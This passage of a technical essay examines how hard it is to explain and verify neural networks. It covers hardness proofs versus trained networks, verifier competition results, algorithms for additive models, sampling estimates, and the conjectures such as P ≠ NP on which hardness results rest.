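| GPT-2 Small, choosing the right name in a sentence | 30% | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, choosing a later year | 4% | 100% | 1% | 100% |

The language results show that many of the connections in the ordinary circuits were unnecessary for these tasks. The image results are harder to interpret. Under Adolfi and colleagues' definition, a sufficient circuit must give the same output as the model even when the model is wrong. The full ResNet-101 is right on only 7% of the difficult photographs, so a circuit that is right on 94% of them doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour. Each circuit is also for one class, such as crocodiles, and its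 accuracy is measured only on images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%.

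## What a worst-case result leaves open

The hardness proofs use networks whose weights theorists chose by hand, rather than by training, so that an input would stand for an assignment to a formula, or a circuit for a clique in a graph. If P ≠ NP, the theorems rule out a fast method that works on every network, but a hospital that wants to explain its one X-ray network doesn't need such a method. Dalcy raises this objection to complexity theory in general in *When Are Results from Computational Complexity Not Too Coarse?*, complaining that encoding 3-SAT in a problem loses the structure of its natural instances.

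### Built networks and trained networks

The network that encodes a 3-SAT formula is unusual. If the formula has 100 variables, each hidden unit has 100 weights, and only three of them are non-zero. If we pick 100 weights at random from −1, 0 and 1, the chance that exactly three are non-zero is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴². Training does not pick weights at random, but there is no obvious reason for it to produce this pattern either.

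The proofs therefore don't show whether trained networks are hard or easy to explain. One family of hard networks is enough for a theorem, so theorists build whichever family makes the proof simplest, and many other networks may be just as hard.

Training could even produce hard cases without anyone picking the weights by hand. Suppose we train a network to check Sudoku solutions. It takes a puzzle and a filled-in grid, and should output 1 if the grid solves the puzzle and 0 otherwise. We can make plenty of training examples by erasing numbers from solved grids. When the network outputs 0 for a wrong solution, we can ask whether the puzzle alone is a sufficient reason for that output. If the network has learned its task perfectly, the answer is yes exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Deciding whether a Sudoku has a solution is NP-complete when the grid can be of any size, so this explanation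 question gets hard as the grid grows, whatever the network's weights are. Most networks don't check puzzles, though, and a real one trained to do so would make mistakes.

### Hardness on average

A claim that typical networks are hard requires an average-case hardness result. Average-case hardness is defined for a probability distribution over the instances of each size. A problem is hard on average for that distribution if no polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly on almost all instances drawn from it, say 99%.

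An NP-complete problem can be easy on average. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a random graph in which each pair of vertices is joined with probability 1/2. If the graph has 10,000 vertices, an algorithm can split them into 2,500 groups of four and look for a group with all six possible edges. Such a group needs four colours, so finding one shows that three are not enough. Each group has all six edges with probability 1/64, so the chance that none of the 2,500 does is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸. Other problems seem hard on average. Much encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large random primes, and would be useless if a fast algorithm could factor even 1% of such products.

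Average-case hardness is more difficult to prove than NP-hardness, partly because the result depends on the distribution of inputs. The distribution of trained networks depends on the data, the architecture, the training algorithm and the random starting weights, and nobody has a description of it that a proof could use. Ordinary reductions don't help much, because they can turn typical formulas into networks that almost never occur. An average-case reduction has to spread its output over a reasonable share of the distribution. Assuming P ≠ NP may also not be enough, since theorists do not know whether it implies that any problem in NP is hard on average.

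The best evidence about trained networks therefore comes from running tools on them. Researchers who face a hard problem can use a solver that sometimes fails to finish, switch to a simpler kind of model, estimate the answer by sampling, or ask an easier question.

### Solvers that usually finish

A modern SAT solver guesses the value of one variable, works out what follows, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds the guesses that caused it. If a and b cannot both be true, it adds the clause ¬a ∨ ¬b to the formula, which rules out that combination in the rest of the search. Such solvers can settle formulas with millions of variables that come from checking chip designs. But they can fail to prove that a random formula has no solution when it has only a thousand variables and about 4.3 clauses per variable. Low treewidth may explain some of the successes, but a comment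 under Dalcy's post points out that formulas can be easy in practice without it.

Neural network verifiers also search by cases, but they first try to avoid the search. Suppose a ReLU unit has the total 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. If x₁ can vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3, the total lies between 1.0 and 1.6, so it is never negative. The ReLU then has no effect, and the unit is linear. Such a unit is called stable. If both inputs can vary from 0 to 1, the total ranges from −0.5 to 2.5, and the verifier may have to treat the positive and negative cases separately. With u unstable units, there are at most 2ᵘ combinations of cases, each a linear program. A network with thousands of units can therefore be easy to verify on a small region, where few of them are unstable.

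Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the July 2026 round of this annual contest for verifiers. The main track had 3,373 questions, each with a time limit, about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164, or 94%. Almost a third of the questions involved small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN answered 91% of the rest. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks. The time limits for VGG16 and for the networks trained to be robust are averages.

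| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Photographs, VGG16 network | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| Photographs, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Photographs, vision transformers | about 70,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Photographs, networks trained to be robust | not given | 6 minutes | 38 of 60 |
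| Traffic signs, binarized networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
| Networks that encode 3-SAT formulas | up to 35,000 | 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |

Katz and colleagues studied the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, when some questions about them took days to answer and the runs on others never finished. Three tools now solve all of those questions.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to answer questions about it. The winner answered every question about VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62% of those about transformers roughly two thousand times smaller. Some of the VGG16 questions let only a single pixel change, which keeps most units stable. Transformers also contain functions that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to bound. The results also depend on how the questions were selected. The transformer benchmark excludes questions that a simple method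 could settle, and the benchmark for robust networks deliberately includes 18 questions that α,β-CROWN had already failed to answer after 1,000 seconds. Those 18 came from a set of 60,000 questions, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or 5%. For one of the six networks, the share was 14%.

These are trained networks, so training does produce cases that the best tools fail to solve. But a timeout doesn't show that a question is hard for every method. Another tool, ACT, reported an answer to all 200 transformer questions. This result needs some caution because the benchmark contains almost no questions with a known counterexample, so if a tool wrongly declared a property true, the error would probably go unnoticed.

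The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where each network encodes a random 3-SAT formula with up to 100 variables, using the method of the hardness proof. Four tools solved all 100 formulas, so even networks built this way are not hard at this size. Two weaker tools, NNV and n2v, found a satisfying input for all 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove any of the other 50 unsatisfiable. The binarized traffic-sign networks showed the same pattern. All 36 answers were counterexamples, and no tool proved that any property holds.

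A counterexample is a certificate that anyone can check by running the network. A verifier's report that a property holds has no equally simple check, and verifiers have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. The winner had one answer marked incorrect, but NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. A new tool, Agate, received 955 penalties because a bug spoiled the counterexamples it reported. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a checkable proof for every property that a tool reports as true.

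### Simpler models

A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the outputs. For these models, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* gives a two-stage algorithm that finds a smallest sufficient reason.

In the first stage, a verifier works out how far each feature could lower the total if it were free to vary. Finding the exact amount can be hard even for a network with one input, but the algorithm only needs to rank the features. Suppose the total is 5 and has to stay at 0 or above, and the verifier has established these ranges:

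| Feature | Could lower the total by |
|---|---|
| A | 3.1 to 3.3 |
| B | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| C | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| D | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The ranges don't overlap, so the ranking is certain. If any two did, the verifier would keep halving them until they separated.

In the second stage, the algorithm fixes features in order from the top of the ranking and looks for the fewest that form a sufficient reason. With nothing fixed, the total could fall by at least 6.5, which is enough to change the prediction. With A fixed, it can fall by at most 4.3, which is not enough, so A alone is a smallest sufficient reason. For n features, a binary search finds where to stop in the ranking with about log₂ n checks of the whole model.

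For a model with 30 features, this takes about five checks of the whole model, compared with up to a billion if every set of features is tried. The first stage adds up to 300 verifier calls, because narrowing a range of width 8 to 1/128 takes ten calls per feature. But each call checks a tiny network with one input, and they can all run in parallel. Separating two features takes longer if they have almost the same effect, though for ReLU networks the number of steps still grows at most linearly with the length of the model's description.

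The table compares this algorithm with the standard method of dropping one feature at a time, which does not guarantee a smallest explanation. It gives the average number of features per explanation and the average time. "By sensitivity" means the method tries to drop the features with the least local effect first.

| Dataset | Smallest explanation | One at a time, fixed order | One at a time, by sensitivity |
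|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

On two of the datasets, the harder task took less time. On the third, it took about twice as long as the fixed-order method but gave explanations about a third of the size.

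Purely additive models can be less accurate, because they cannot represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature. Refaeli and colleagues extended the approach in November 2026 to models in which small groups of features interact. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for such models in general, so the new algorithms require either groups with little overlap or a stricter definition of a sufficient reason.

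The effect of a group depends on which of its features are free, so the verifier has to compute a range for the effect of each combination. A group of three features has seven combinations with at least one free feature, and a group of six has 63. An integer programming solver then searches for the smallest explanation twice, once using the optimistic end of every range and once using the pessimistic end. If both searches give the same size, the pessimistic answer is a smallest explanation. Otherwise the verifier halves the ranges and the solver repeats both searches. The number of rounds grows at most linearly with the length of the model's description.

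In tests with groups of two, the version with the stricter definition was faster on average than both one-at-a-time methods on eight of nine datasets. On Adult, a dataset of census records, it took 63 seconds per explanation, compared with 2,200 for the fixed order. On California Housing, which has only eight features, it took 72 seconds, compared with 19. Its explanations were the smallest on only four datasets, because the stricter definition can require extra features. The version for groups with little overlap gave the smallest explanations on all nine. On German Credit, its explanations contained 31% of the features on average, compared with 66% for the fixed order.

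Larger groups soon become impractical. On a bike-sharing dataset, increasing the group size from two to four raised the model's accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%. The algorithm solved essentially every case with groups of two, but with groups of four it finished only 1,096 of 3,450 within the one-hour limit per case.

Someone with an ordinary network can detect its main interactions and train a sparse additive model that includes them. Refaeli and colleagues tried this on two medical datasets and lost about three percentage points of accuracy on each. The guarantee applies to the new model, not the original network, so this helps only if people are willing to use the replacement.

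### Estimating by sampling

Counting the inputs on which an MLP outputs 1 is #P-hard, but estimating their share is easy. We draw N inputs at random, run the network on each, and take the share that gives 1. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this estimate is off by more than ε is at most

2e^(−2Nε²).

We need 26,492 samples to be within one percentage point with 99% confidence. This holds for 20 features or 20,000, because the formula does not include the number of features. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

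Sampling works here because an error of one percentage point is acceptable. For a network with 100 binary features, one percentage point is more than 10²⁸ inputs, so the estimate can be far from the exact count. If the network outputs 1 on a single input, the chance that 26,492 samples include it is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, and the estimate will almost certainly be 0. That is well within one percentage point of the true share, but it doesn't show whether the network ever outputs 1. Rare outputs also increase the number of samples needed for relative accuracy. If the true share is one in a million, it takes about 400 million samples to have a 95% chance of being within 10% of it.

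We can estimate SHAP scores in a similar way if the features are independent. Each sample consists of a random input and a random order of the features. Following that order, we replace the random values one at a time with those of the input being explained, and record how the output changes each time. Suppose we want to explain the output on (1, 1, 0) of the small network that outputs x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0. One sample might be the random input (0, 0, 1) with the order x₃, x₁, x₂.

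| Step | Input | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random input | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | |
| Set x₃ to 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −1 for x₃ |
| Set x₁ to 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 for x₁ |
| Set x₂ to 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | +1 for x₂ |

Over many samples, the averages approach the exact scores of 1/4 for x₁, 3/8 for x₂ and −1/8 for x₃. Each change lies between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as before, so the bound becomes 2e^(−Nε²/2). By this bound, about 106,000 samples are enough to get a single score within 0.01 with 99% confidence. For a model with 100 features, about 198,000 samples are enough to get all the scores within 0.01 at once with the same confidence. Each sample takes 101 runs of the model, so the total is about 20 million runs, which is practical for a small network.

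The estimates are less useful for comparing features whose scores are nearly equal, or for deciding whether a tiny score is positive. Marzouk and colleagues' hardness proof for majority votes depends on such a score. It is positive if the encoded formula has a solution, but it can be too small to detect with any realistic number of samples. Dependent features cause a different problem. Conditional SHAP averages over data that match the known values, and if ten binary features are known, even a dataset with thousands of rows may contain no match.

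Sampling bounds hold only with high probability. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the bounds that verifiers use to compute a range certain to contain the exact score. The paper describes the method as a first step towards exact SHAP scores for neural networks, and suggests using it to test the accuracy of sampling methods.

### Settling for a subset-minimal explanation

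For general networks, most tools with guarantees find only a subset-minimal sufficient reason. A greedy method can do this with n checks by trying to drop each feature once. One pass is enough because an insufficient set of features stays insufficient when more are removed, so a feature that could not be dropped earlier cannot be dropped later.

For an image with 784 pixels, the greedy method makes 784 checks. At one second per check, it finishes in about 13 minutes. There are about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, so checking them all for a smaller explanation would take about 77,000 years. Exhaustive search can fail even with only 20 features. Refaeli and colleagues ran it on the German Credit dataset, which has that many, and it solved none of 200 cases within the time limit.

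If the explanation is small, even fewer checks are needed. A tool can put the features in a list and use binary search to find the shortest initial part of the list that is a sufficient reason. The last feature in that part is necessary, so the tool keeps it, discards everything after it, and searches the features before it in the same way. An explanation with ten of 784 features takes eleven searches of about ten checks each. The program VeriX+ uses a related method that frees whole blocks of features with one check. On Adult, its explanations were about as small as those of Refaeli and colleagues' algorithm, but its median time was 332 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for theirs.

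A subset-minimal explanation can be larger than the smallest one. How much larger depends on the order of the tests, and finding a good order is a matter of luck. In the table for additive models, ordering by sensitivity gave nearly the smallest explanations on Credit but hardly helped on Breast Cancer.

The difference in size can matter to a reader. The model predicted no disease for one patient in a heart disease dataset. Refaeli and colleagues' algorithm gave an explanation with five features: the type of chest pain, the resting ECG, angina during exercise, the slope of one ECG section, and the result of a thalassaemia test. The greedy method, with features ordered by sensitivity, gave one with eight. Both explanations are correct. Five is provably the fewest possible under the stricter definition, though four might be enough under the ordinary one.

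If a check times out, the tool keeps the feature, so the explanation is still correct but may not be minimal.

### In defence of worst-case results

Defenders of worst-case analysis can accept that all these methods work and still object that a method without a guarantee may fail without anyone noticing. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* gives an example. In one experiment, the researchers replaced every verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This cut the average time on Credit from 133 seconds to 5, and the explanations looked better because they were shorter, with 2.7 features instead of 3.8. But when a verifier checked them afterwards, only 31% were sufficient, and on HELOC only 25% were. The samples had missed narrow dips in the functions, and nothing in the output distinguished the wrong explanations from the right ones. Sampling estimates averages well, but a sufficient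 reason must hold for every value of the free features, so a single value that the samples miss can invalidate it.

Deliberately constructed networks can also appear outside proofs, because a supplier may want to hide something in a network. An auditor who has reason to distrust the supplier therefore can't assume that the network is typical. Two VNN-COMP benchmarks show that networks can be built to hinder verification. One includes networks rewritten by ReluSplitter, a program that makes a network harder to verify by increasing its number of unstable units without changing the function it computes. The two best tools still answered all 120 questions in that benchmark, but PyRAT, which came third overall, answered 94. The other benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers deliberately made hard to find. The competition's winner found 45 of them and PyRAT found seven.

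Finally, a hardness proof shows which guarantees a tool cannot combine. If P ≠ NP, no tool can find a smallest sufficient reason for every MLP, always be right, and always finish in polynomial time. A verifier-based search is not guaranteed to finish in polynomial time, an additive model is less general than an MLP, and the greedy method is not guaranteed to find a smallest reason. Replacing the verifier with samples makes the result uncertain.

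## The unproven assumptions behind hardness results

Nobody has proved that finding a smallest sufficient reason or a smallest circuit takes more than polynomial time. Theorists have proved only that a fast method for either would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. In the supplement to their paper, Adolfi and colleagues list the two unproven conjectures that their hardness results rely on: P ≠ NP (Conjecture 1) and FPT ≠ W[1] (Conjecture 2).

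### The form of a conditional result

A conditional result is a theorem of the form "if this conjecture is true, then no fast algorithm exists". Adolfi and colleagues usually state theirs in the equivalent form "if a fast algorithm exists, then this conjecture is false". Their first theorem about circuits is that if a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a small sufficient circuit exists for a given input, then P = NP. The proof shows that such an algorithm could be used to solve Clique, an NP-hard problem, in polynomial time. This proof doesn't rely on any conjecture. We need to assume P ≠ NP only to conclude that the algorithm does not exist.

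The next theorem has the same form. If the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in twelve quantities together, including the network's depth and the circuit's size, then FPT = W[1].

The table gives the assumption that each kind of hardness result needs.

| The problem is | We want to rule out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| NP-hard or coNP-hard | a polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP |
| NP-hard | a fast algorithm that makes random choices and is usually right | some NP problem has no such algorithm |
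| Σ₂ᵖ-hard | a polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP |
| Σ₂ᵖ-hard | a polynomial-time algorithm that can call an ideal solver for NP problems | the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse to its second level |
| #P-hard | exact counting in polynomial time | some #P problem has no polynomial-time algorithm (P ≠ NP is enough) |
| para-NP-hard | an XP algorithm | P ≠ NP |
| W[1]-hard or coW[1]-hard | an FPT algorithm | FPT ≠ W[1] |
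| W[2]-hard | an FPT algorithm | FPT ≠ W[2] (FPT ≠ W[1] is enough) |

The same theorem can therefore support several conclusions, some of which need stronger assumptions than others. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find smallest sufficient reasons in MLPs. But P ≠ NP is not enough to show that this would remain true if the algorithm could use a perfect verifier.

The #P-hardness results rely on the weakest assumption. If P = NP, a 1983 theorem by Larry Stockmeyer implies that a program could approximate, in polynomial time, the number of inputs on which a network outputs 1. But nobody knows how to compute the exact number in polynomial time, even assuming P = NP, so exact SHAP scores might still be intractable.

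### Stronger and weaker assumptions

If P = NP, then the polynomial hierarchy collapses to P and FPT = W[1]. FPT = W[1] follows because a polynomial-time algorithm for Clique takes nᶜ steps for every k, which is an FPT running time with f(k) = 1, and every problem in W[1] has an FPT reduction to Clique. So FPT ≠ W[1] implies P ≠ NP, which makes it the stronger and riskier assumption.

Nobody has proved the converse, that P would equal NP if FPT equaled W[1]. If someone found an algorithm for Clique that takes 2ᵏ·n³ steps, FPT would equal W[1], but P and NP could still differ, because the algorithm would take exponential time when k is half the number of vertices. Finding a small sufficient circuit would remain NP-complete, but the proof that it stays hard for shallow networks and small circuits would no longer rule out a fast algorithm for those cases.

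The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3-SAT on n variables needs time exponential in n, is stronger still, because it implies FPT ≠ W[1]. To see why, suppose an algorithm could solve Clique on N vertices in f(k)·N³ steps. We could use it to decide whether three colours are enough for a graph with n vertices:

1. Split the vertices into k groups of n/k.
2. For each group, list the colourings that have no conflict inside the group. There are at most 3 to the power n/k.
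3. Build a new graph with one vertex for each listed colouring. Join two colourings from different groups if they don't conflict with each other.
4. Look for a clique of k vertices. It contains one colouring per group, and together they colour the whole graph.

The new graph has at most k·3^(n/k) vertices, so the search takes about f(k)·k³·3^(3n/k) steps. With k = 30 this grows like 3^(n/10), and with k = 300 like 3^(n/100). A large enough k would make the exponential growth as slow as we liked. After a preliminary step that reduces the number of clauses, 3-SAT translates into three-colouring with little growth in size. 3-SAT would therefore be just as easy, and ETH would be false.

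ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so it supported that conjecture until new algorithms refuted ETH in October 2026. The implication runs only one way, so FPT ≠ W[1] was not refuted with it. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, points out that nobody knows how to turn the new algorithms into one for Clique whose exponent grows more slowly than k.

The remaining evidence for FPT ≠ W[1] is mainly the history of work on Clique. The best general method dates from 1985 and uses matrix multiplication. To find a clique of 12 vertices, it lists all cliques of four and treats each as a single vertex of a new graph. It joins two of these if their eight vertices form a clique, then looks for a triangle. The new graph has up to N = n⁴ vertices, and a program can find a triangle in it about as fast as it can multiply two N-by-N matrices.

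In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that does this multiplication in about N^2.25 steps (Fortnow, *Open No More*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). For 12 vertices this gives about n⁹ steps instead of the n¹² of exhaustive search. In general the exponent is 3k/4, which still grows in proportion to k. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November that 2.25 is the best possible exponent for the multiplication, so faster multiplication can't reduce 3k/4 any further.

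A long record of failed attempts to disprove an assumption is weaker evidence for it than it used to seem. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow listed assumptions that nobody could be completely confident about, including the strong form of ETH and the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate certain problems. He thought nobody was likely to disprove such assumptions soon. Ten years later, the strong form of ETH had been disproved and OpenAI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

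### What P = NP would change in practice

A formal proof of a theorem is a certificate, since a program can check it line by line. If P = NP, a program could therefore find a proof of any theorem in time polynomial in the proof's length. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls an old joke that anyone who proved P = NP would win all seven million-dollar Millennium Prizes, because they could use the result to solve the other six problems.

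The joke depends on the algorithm being fast enough to run, but P = NP would hold even if the best algorithm for 3-SAT took 10³⁰⁰ times n² steps. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), the cryptographer Nicky Mouha likewise says that if P = NP, almost all encryption would become breakable in theory, but not necessarily in practice.

We know an algorithm that would find certificates in polynomial time if P = NP. Levin described it in 1973. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter programs more of the running time, and checks everything they print until one of them prints a valid certificate. If a fast program for finding certificates exists, this search is slower than that program by a constant factor, plus the time spent checking. But the factor roughly doubles with every bit of the program's length. For a program of 1,000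 bits, or 125 bytes, it is about 10³⁰¹.

Fortnow notes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that SAT solvers and neural networks can work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP.

### The evidence for P ≠ NP

Fortnow describes an engineer at Meta who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. The same is true of tens of thousands of other problems in logic, scheduling, route planning and other areas. All of these problems translate into each other, so a fast algorithm for any one would solve them all.

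Because the problems are equivalent, these failures are evidence about one problem attacked from many sides, not tens of thousands of separate pieces of evidence. The variety still matters, since specialists in each field brought different tools and had their own reasons to want an answer. But the failures only show that the algorithm, if one exists, is hard for people to find. In October 2026, researchers and AI companies announced several algorithms that people had failed to find for decades. Chukhin's examples include one by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Their algorithm takes n^1.9992 steps, where many theorists had thought about n² were needed. None of the new algorithms solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

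The study of approximation provides more structured evidence that P ≠ NP. A random assignment makes a three-literal clause false with probability 1/8, so it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses of a 3-SAT formula on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard, even for formulas that some assignment satisfies completely. Several other problems have a threshold like this, with a simple algorithm on one side and an NP-hardness proof on the other. If P = NP, both sides are easy, and it would be an odd coincidence that the known algorithms reach these thresholds but never pass them.

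Some mathematicians see evidence for P ≠ NP in their own work. In October 2026 an OpenAI model settled an old question in number theory by proving that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. Its proof was eight pages long, and Ben Green of Oxford shortened it to five. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman said that the existence of such proofs strongly suggests P ≠ NP, according to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. The proof was easy to check, yet experts had failed to find it for decades, which illustrates the gap between checking a proof and finding one. But because a computer did find it, the example is weak evidence about the limits of computers.

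### Those who disagree

Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, including 88% of respondents to a poll of researchers that Gasarch published in 2019. The best-known dissenter is Donald Knuth, who thinks that P = NP but that nobody will ever find a polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete problems. He argues that there are so many possible polynomial-time programs that it would be surprising if all of them failed.

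Graph theory has a precedent for an algorithm that exists but that nobody knows. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's theory implies that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a graph fits into three-dimensional space without any knotted loops, but it doesn't supply the algorithm. If Knuth is right, the hardness theorems about networks remain correct but no longer rule out polynomial-time algorithms. People who build interpretability tools would be no better off, because they still wouldn't know those algorithms.

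A few researchers suspect that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle the question. Luo and Xu (2026), in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness*, illustrate what this means with a small formula. Suppose we have read three of its four clauses:

(x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y)

Only x = y = 1 makes all three clauses true. If the unread clause is x ∨ y, the formula has a solution, and if it is ¬x ∨ ¬y, it has none. Both possibilities are consistent with the three clauses we have read, so we can't deduce from them whether the formula has a solution. Similarly, a statement is independent of a set of axioms if it is true in some mathematical structures that obey the axioms and false in others. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that such statements exist for any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and that a program can list. Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP is independent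 in this way.

A polynomial-time program for 3-SAT either exists or does not, even if no one can prove which. If none exists, no tool can find a smallest sufficient reason for every MLP in polynomial time.

### Lower bounds that need no assumption

Theorists have proved some problems hard without relying on conjectures. EXP is the class of problems that a program can solve in time 2 to the power of a polynomial in n, and P ≠ EXP is a theorem. The proof uses diagonalization, which constructs a problem that every fast program gets wrong on at least one input.

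The following problem can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time. The input is the code of a program, n symbols long, and the correct answer is yes unless that program answers yes within 2ⁿ steps when run on its own code. We can find the answer in exponential time by running the program for 2ⁿ steps. Now suppose some polynomial-time program q also solves the problem. If necessary, we add unused lines to q until it finishes within 2ⁿ steps when run on its own code. The correct answer for that input is then the opposite of q's answer, so q does not solve the problem.

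Some natural problems are at least as hard as everything in EXP, so they provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. One example is deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board. The explanation problems in NP, Σ₂ᵖ and #P are not known to be this hard. A program can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory by trying the cases one at a time and reusing the space. They therefore belong to PSPACE, the class of all problems solvable with polynomial memory, and nobody has proved that even PSPACE differs from P.

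In parameterized complexity, diagonalization shows that some problems in XP are not FPT. It does not show that Clique is one of them.

Another kind of unconditional bound, which needs no assumption about P and NP, applies to methods that can run a network but cannot see its weights. For any chosen input of 100 binary features, a single step unit can output 1 on that input and 0 on all others. Its weights are 1 for each feature that is 1 in the chosen input and −1 for each that is 0, and its bias is minus the number of ones. Someone who can only try inputs cannot distinguish this unit from one that always outputs 0 until they try the chosen input, which takes about 2⁹⁹ attempts on average. Anyone who can read the weights can tell the two units apart immediately, so the argument doesn't apply to tools that analyse the weights.

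The remaining results concern Boolean circuits. A program that takes T steps on inputs of length n translates into a circuit with about T log T gates for that length, so proving that some problem in NP needs more than polynomially many gates would prove P ≠ NP. For unrestricted circuits, according to Chukhin, theorists cannot yet prove even that some problem in NP needs more than a constant multiple of n gates.

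Complexity theorists can prove much more about circuits of constant depth, in which each "and" or "or" gate may have any number of inputs but no path passes through more than a fixed number of gates. One example is parity, the question of whether the number of ones among N bits is odd. A depth-two circuit can compute parity with one "or" of many "and" gates. Each "and" gate has to check all N bits, because flipping an unchecked bit would change the right answer. It therefore recognises only one input, and since half of all inputs have odd parity, the circuit needs 2^(N−1) "and" gates, or about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 bits. More layers reduce the number of gates, but for any fixed depth it still grows faster than every polynomial.

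Exhaustive search for a clique of k vertices can also be written as a depth-two circuit, with one "and" gate for each set of k vertices. Chukhin proved that, on graphs with n vertices, circuits of any fixed depth need at least n^(ck) gates for some constant c > 0, for cliques up to a size that depends on the depth. Each input describes an edge between two vertices, but the output has to depend on all k vertices of the clique, so some gate in between must combine information about a few of these vertices into information about many. If the clique is hidden at random, any particular gate is very unlikely to do this, so the circuit needs a huge number of gates.

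In this restricted setting, the exponent must therefore grow with k, as it would for all programs if FPT ≠ W[1]. We can infer little about general programs from this, because no small constant-depth circuit can compute parity, yet an ordinary program computes it in a single pass over the input.

### Three barriers to a proof

Theorists have also proved that certain methods cannot settle P versus NP.

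The first such result, from 1975, concerns oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any instance of one fixed problem in a single step. The proof that P ≠ EXP still works if every program has the same oracle, because a program that runs another can pass the other's questions to the oracle. Theorists say that such a proof relativizes. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that the answer to P versus NP depends on the oracle. With an oracle for one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, P equals NP, since a single question reveals whether any certificate passes the check. P and NP differ with another oracle, which contains secret strings, at most one of each length, and confirms a string only when asked about it. Deciding whether a secret string of length n exists is then in NP, with the string as its certificate, but a polynomial-time program can try only a tiny share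 of the 2ⁿ candidates. A proof that relativizes would give the same answer for both oracles, so it cannot settle P versus NP. Gasarch cautions in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that such theorems exclude only a precisely defined kind of technique, whereas researchers would like to know whether all known techniques fail.

Lower bounds for restricted circuits avoid the oracle problem because their proofs analyze the computation itself. In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found that these proofs face a different obstacle. Most of them identify a property that most functions have but no function with a small circuit has. For constant-depth circuits, one such property is that the function still varies after we fix most of its inputs at random. A program can usually test for the property quickly, given the full table of the function's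 values. Razborov and Rudich called such proofs natural. But cryptographers believe that small circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, whose tables no fast test can distinguish from random ones. A natural proof that some problem in NP needs large circuits would provide such a test, and so would break the kind of encryption we expect to be secure if P ≠ NP. This barrier is itself conditional, since nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist.

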